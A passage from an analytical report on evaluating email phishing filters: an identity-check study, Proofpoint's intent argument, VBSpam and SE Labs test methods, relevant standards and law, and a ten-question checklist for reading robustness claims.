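If the sender claims to be a colleague, the filter compares the sender's domain with the recipient's. The knowledge base started with 3,650 organisations, and an automated search agent can add a new one in about seven minutes. In a check of 100 organisations, 97% of the domains the agent found were correct, and it found 93% of the correct domains.

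The filter caught 91% of newer phishing from the Nazario collection and 86% of 14,672 personalised lures written by a language model. It wrongly flagged 25 of 2,103 legitimate emails, or 1.19%. The abstract gives 0.81%, but that is SpamAssassin's rate in the same test. Both conditions matter. Without the second, the share of legitimate emails wrongly flagged rose to 13.8%, because honest organisations often send mail from domains other than their own, for instance through a newsletter service.

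The results look worse when the test includes phishing outside the filter's scope. The researchers reported a recall of 84% on E-PhishLLM, but counted only the 2,529 of its 8,308 phishing emails that imitate real organisations. If the filter missed all the others, its recall on the full set would be 25%. The filter's limited scope may partly explain why it scored close to zero in Chen and colleagues' benchmark. In the large collection of reported phishing, 32% of emails impersonated no organisation. The filter also doesn't attempt to catch mail from hijacked accounts.

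A small field test with three volunteers and 9,369 emails gave a precision of 90%, but 87 of the emails were simulated phishing sent by the researchers. The published figures imply 93 correct flags and 10 false alarms. Without the simulated emails, the filter would have had 6 correct flags and 10 false alarms, a precision of 38%. Ten false alarms is low for three mailboxes, so the filter may still be useful, but the 90% depends on how much phishing the researchers added.

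An identity check is much less sensitive to rewording than a text classifier. A sender can rewrite every sentence without changing the mismatch between the claimed organisation and the domain. To avoid the check, the sender has to either control a genuine account or make the claim vaguer, which probably makes the lure less convincing.

### Proofpoint's case for judging intent

Proofpoint, which sells email security, argues that filters should judge a message by its purpose instead of by whether it looks unusual. The Hacker News presented the argument in October 2026 with an example from the company's conference. Someone contacted more than 30 estate agents at one firm, using a different account and asking about a different property each time. The questions were ordinary, such as whether a home was still open for inspection, and every conversation ended with an invitation to a video meeting.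 The link in the invitation began at a genuine Google address and redirected to an unrelated site.

The example is good evidence against relying on odd wording or past correspondence, since estate agents constantly hear from strangers. It is weaker evidence for judging intent from text, because real buyers also ask for video meetings, and the supplier and the impostor in the invoice example both ask for payment. A filter that correctly identifies the request is still subject to the total variation limit.

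The redirect and the same request arriving in 30 threads revealed this campaign. A system that compares messages across an organisation can detect the repeated request, and the limit for single messages doesn't apply to it. Proofpoint's approach may do this well, but examples chosen by a vendor can't show how often it works or how many false alarms it raises.

### What product certificates measure

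Two independent laboratories, Virus Bulletin and SE Labs, test commercial email filters and give awards. Their methods are very different.

| | VBSpam (Virus Bulletin) | SE Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious mail | Real mail, mostly from spam traps | Targeted attacks built in the laboratory |
| Legitimate mail | Discussion lists and newsletters | Real and laboratory-made messages |
| Payment fraud by reply | No separate category | Included, using a replica company |
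| Score | Catch rate minus a penalty for false alarms | Points for what happens to each message |
| Rewriting after a verdict | None | None described |

Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam methodology* sets out the scoring:

**final score = spam catch rate − 5 × weighted FPR**

The weighted false positive rate counts newsletters a fifth as much as other legitimate mail. The basic award requires a score of at least 98 and reasonably fast delivery. A filter that caught 99.9% of spam could have a weighted false positive rate of up to 0.38% and still pass. The higher award, VBSpam+, requires a catch rate of at least 99.5%, no false positives on ordinary legitimate mail, and a false positive rate of at most 2.5% on newsletters.

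In the June 2026 test, eight products earned VBSpam+ and one earned the basic award. These nine caught between 99.52% and 99.99% of the 11,004 emails that linked to phishing or malware sites. Rspamd, an open-source filter, caught 55% of them and had a false positive rate of 3.3%. The test can clearly separate strong products from weak ones on this kind of mail.

It is much less informative about false alarms. Of the 99,011 emails, only 1,177 were ordinary legitimate mail. A product with no false alarms on these could still have an FPR of up to 0.25% at 95% confidence, or 250 false alarms per 100,000 legitimate emails. This upper limit also assumes that mail from discussion lists is a random sample of the customer's own mail, but few companies' mail resembles it.

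Virus Bulletin's phishing figures have similar limits. It defines phishing as mail with a link to malware or to a page that steals passwords, which leaves out the invoice fraud. It tests only with mail found in the wild and doesn't simulate spear phishing. Spam traps also tend to receive many copies of the same campaign, so the 11,004 emails probably amount to far fewer independent tests. Virus Bulletin replaces the original recipient's address throughout each message, which can break DKIM signatures, so authentication may work differently than in a customer's mailbox.

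Vendors can also choose between a public and a private test. About half of the products in June were tested privately, with no published results. A vendor can't withdraw from a public test once it has started, but it can choose not to enter if it expects a poor result. Between official tests, vendors receive weekly feedback that includes the emails their products got wrong. They can use this to adapt their filters to the test mail, but the senders in the test never change their emails in response.

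SE Labs' *Advanced Security* (2025) describes a test closer to a targeted attack. The testers build scenarios such as an urgent payment request and make several versions of each. For payment fraud, they set up a small company with named employees, clients and suppliers, using web domains typically more than a year old. They confirm that each attack works on an unprotected computer, then send it to the protected ones and check the result immediately and again after 24 hours.

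The versions differ in details such as the attachment, the link or whether the sender's address is forged. Testers do not reword a blocked message and try again, so the method is a fixed test of more realistic mail. Average users would not easily confuse the legitimate messages with malicious mail, so a filter that flags honest payment requests could still do well on them. The attacks also come from different addresses than the legitimate mail, so a filter might tell the two apart by source instead of content.

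SE Labs awards 10 points for stopping a threat, 6 for putting it in a quarantine that the user can open, and −10 for letting it into the inbox. Legitimate messages earn or lose points in the opposite direction. Cisco advertises a "94% Total Accuracy Rating" from a 2026 test, and readers could easily take this to mean that the product stopped 94% of attacks. If a rating is the share of the maximum points, and the product handled all legitimate mail perfectly, very different results could produce 94% on the threats:

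| Stopped | User quarantine | Inbox | Share of threat points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0% | 3% | 94% |
| 85% | 15% | 0% | 94% |

A buyer should therefore look up the number of threats that reached the inbox in the full report.

Vendors also publish their own comparisons. Microsoft (2026) compares Defender with rival products every quarter, using data from real attacks instead of synthetic tests. Real customer mail is better test data than mail from spam traps, but Microsoft chooses the data and sells one of the products.

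### What standards and law require

No major standard or law sets a minimum level of robustness for email filters. The June VBSpam test followed a standard from AMTSO, an association for security testing, but that standard only covers how testers conduct and disclose a test.

The US standards agency NIST discusses certified defences in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2, 2025). It considers randomised smoothing and formal verification leading defences against altered inputs, but warns about the computing power they need and a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Formal verification also scales poorly and supports only some kinds of network. The document is guidance, so it can't make a vendor "NIST certified" as robust.

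The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, from 2021, groups methods for assessing robustness as statistical, formal or empirical. The second, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods. Neither defines which rewrites of a phishing email a proof should cover, so a vendor could follow the method correctly and prove robustness only to a few synonym swaps.

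The EU AI Act requires robustness, including resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail, only from systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission gives spam filters as an example of AI with minimal or no risk. Systems that protect critical infrastructure can be high-risk, but the Act's recitals exclude components used only for cybersecurity, so a power company's email filter would normally fall outside this category. A product that also evaluates employees' behaviour, such as by rating how often they click on phishing, might fall under the separate rules on AI at work. For an ordinary filter, a claim of compliance with the Act is almost no evidence of robustness.

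### A checklist for reading a robustness claim

1. **Does the claim cover the text or the whole message?** A good result for a text classifier doesn't show how the full system handles links, attachments and sender checks, and the reverse is also true.
2. **Which kinds of phishing did the test leave out?** Common omissions are requests to reply or phone, QR codes and mail from hijacked accounts.
3. **Is the evidence a test score, a statistical bound or a proof?** For a bound, look for the source of the messages. For a proof, look for the exact set of permitted changes.
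4. **How did the rewrites come about?** The report should name the language model and say whether it swapped words, paraphrased sentences or wrote freely.
5. **Who checked that the rewrites were still phishing?** The people checking should not have known which ones the filter missed.
6. **What was the FPR at the same threshold?** The answer should include the number of legitimate emails and where they came from.
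7. **Could the sender try again?** Look for the number of attempts, the feedback after each one and what the sender knew about the filter.
8. **How many independent lures were there?** Thousands of rewrites of 50 lures are still only 50 lures.
9. **Which version did the testers use, and when?** For a filter built on a language model, this includes the model's version and the prompt.
10. **Who decided what to publish?** A vendor that can run private tests first, or choose among several laboratories, may show only its best result.

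A buyer can reject outright any claim that doesn't answer the sixth question, because a filter that blocks all mail would satisfy that claim. Missing answers to the other questions narrow the claim. For example, if a report doesn't mention repeated attempts, the buyer should assume that the sender had only one.
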